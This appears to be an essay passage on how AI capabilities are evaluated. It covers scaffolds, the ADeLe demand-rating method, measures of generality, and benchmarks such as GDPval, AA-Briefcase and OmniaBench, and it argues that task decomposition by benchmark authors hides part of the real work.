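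Scaffolds complicate these tests too. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, because companies often don't disclose its parts and people will use it with its tools anyway. They concede that this makes a model seem more intelligent when somebody builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A search engine can also spoil a test of memory, because the system can look up the answer.

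*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The method rates how much of each ability an existing question requires, instead of using a separate test for each ability. It has 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five are for areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains.

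In one classic puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. After checking that a language model's ratings agreed well with people's, the researchers used it to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the 18 scales. They then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each scale, they plotted each model's success against the level of demand, and they used the resulting curves to estimate the model's abilities.

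Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands more of the second ability than the model has. Zhou and colleagues make more precise predictions by training a simple program for each model on the demand ratings and the model's past results.

These predictions were more accurate than those of two alternatives, one based on numerical representations of a question's text and the other a language model fine-tuned to predict success. The advantage was greatest on tasks and entire benchmarks that the predictors had not seen. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the study helps explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. The same model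 passes one test and fails another because some tests need only basic logic and others need much more.

Successful prediction on unseen benchmarks is evidence that different tasks share demands, and that a model's success doesn't depend only on having met each kind of test before. Familiarity still plays some part, since one of the scales measures how unusual a question is. The bigger limitation is that ADeLe's questions are self-contained items from existing benchmarks, so its predictive accuracy may not carry over to a week of office work. The study also didn't compare scaffolds. Running the same questions with and without a scaffold would show which abilities the scaffold raises, and so how specialised it is.

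Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that evaluators need to appeal to underlying abilities. They point out that models rank differently on ARC than they do by user preference, and they define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks. This is the score S(*m*, *h*, *D*) without the scaffold.

But they argue that an average isn't enough, because one system may fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails trivial ones. They therefore plot success against difficulty and treat a system as more general if its successes are less spread out along the curve. This measure can't be used alone, because their formula rates a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder as eight times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 4. Rating tasks by difficulty is also already close to what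 ADeLe does, except that ADeLe uses 18 scales instead of one.

### Who divides the job into tasks

All these tests depend on someone having already divided work into tasks. In Lao Mein's example, a developer breaks a job into pieces that a model can manage and writes a prompt for each. Benchmark authors do something similar because judges need a complete set of inputs and a finished product to grade. The author decides what needs doing, which files matter and when the work is finished. Work that produces nothing to grade, such as calming an angry customer or noticing that a project is going wrong, tends to be left out.

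This help doesn't show up in the scaffold gain, because it can raise the score with either scaffold, but it may be substantial. The band's technician would normally have to ask the musicians what they want to hear, notice that the bass player forgot to mention an accordion, and settle any disagreements. In the GDPval version, all the answers are in the request.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured part of the effect. They shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find figures in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Even the short versions asked for a particular piece of work, so the agent didn't have to discover that the work needed doing.

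Longer projects can contain the same kind of help. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase around business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, which seems to answer at least part of the complaint that GDPval tests only one-off documents. However, a model does each of the 91 tasks in a separate run, without its earlier work, and later tasks may come with standard versions of what it should have produced in earlier weeks. This makes scores easier to compare, but it also means that a model's mistakes in one task don't affect later ones.

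*OmniaBench* (2026), from teams at Huawei Cloud and Peking University, adds some of the missing conversation. It lists 354 kinds of activity, drawn from app stores, product documents and industry sources, and uses simulated workplaces in which an agent may have to question a user and adapt to the answers. On the 644 hardest tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.1%. However, each simulated workplace has an average of 65 tools, many made for that activity. The agent has to choose among them, but someone else has already worked out which operations the job requires.

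Defenders of these tests can reply that people get this help too, since companies divide work among their staff and managers write instructions. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as real ones. The model also has to match the work of the professional who wrote the task, and who therefore knew more about it. An agent that can do such tasks can take over work that companies now pay people to do, no matter who divides it up.

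They can also point out that longer tasks are not much harder in the O\*NET study. Mertens and colleagues found that success fell by only 6.6 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long. On METR's software tasks, success fell about four times as steeply, measured in log-odds. If a long task were ten short ones in a row, each with a 60% chance of success, an agent would complete all ten only 0.6% of the time. But even a 20-hour task in the O\*NET study came as a short, complete description and needed at most 700 words in reply. Much of the difficulty of a long job may lie in the parts that this format removes.

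Dividing a job into tasks is cognitive work, so a truly random sample of the kind Greenblatt proposed would include it, along with deciding what to do first and whom to ask. The ten-faculty framework would test planning directly, though an exercise with a stated goal leaves out the work of choosing that goal. A more direct test would give an agent the same job twice with the same scaffold, once as a general responsibility and once as a list of well-specified tasks. The difference in results would show how much the person who wrote the list had contributed.
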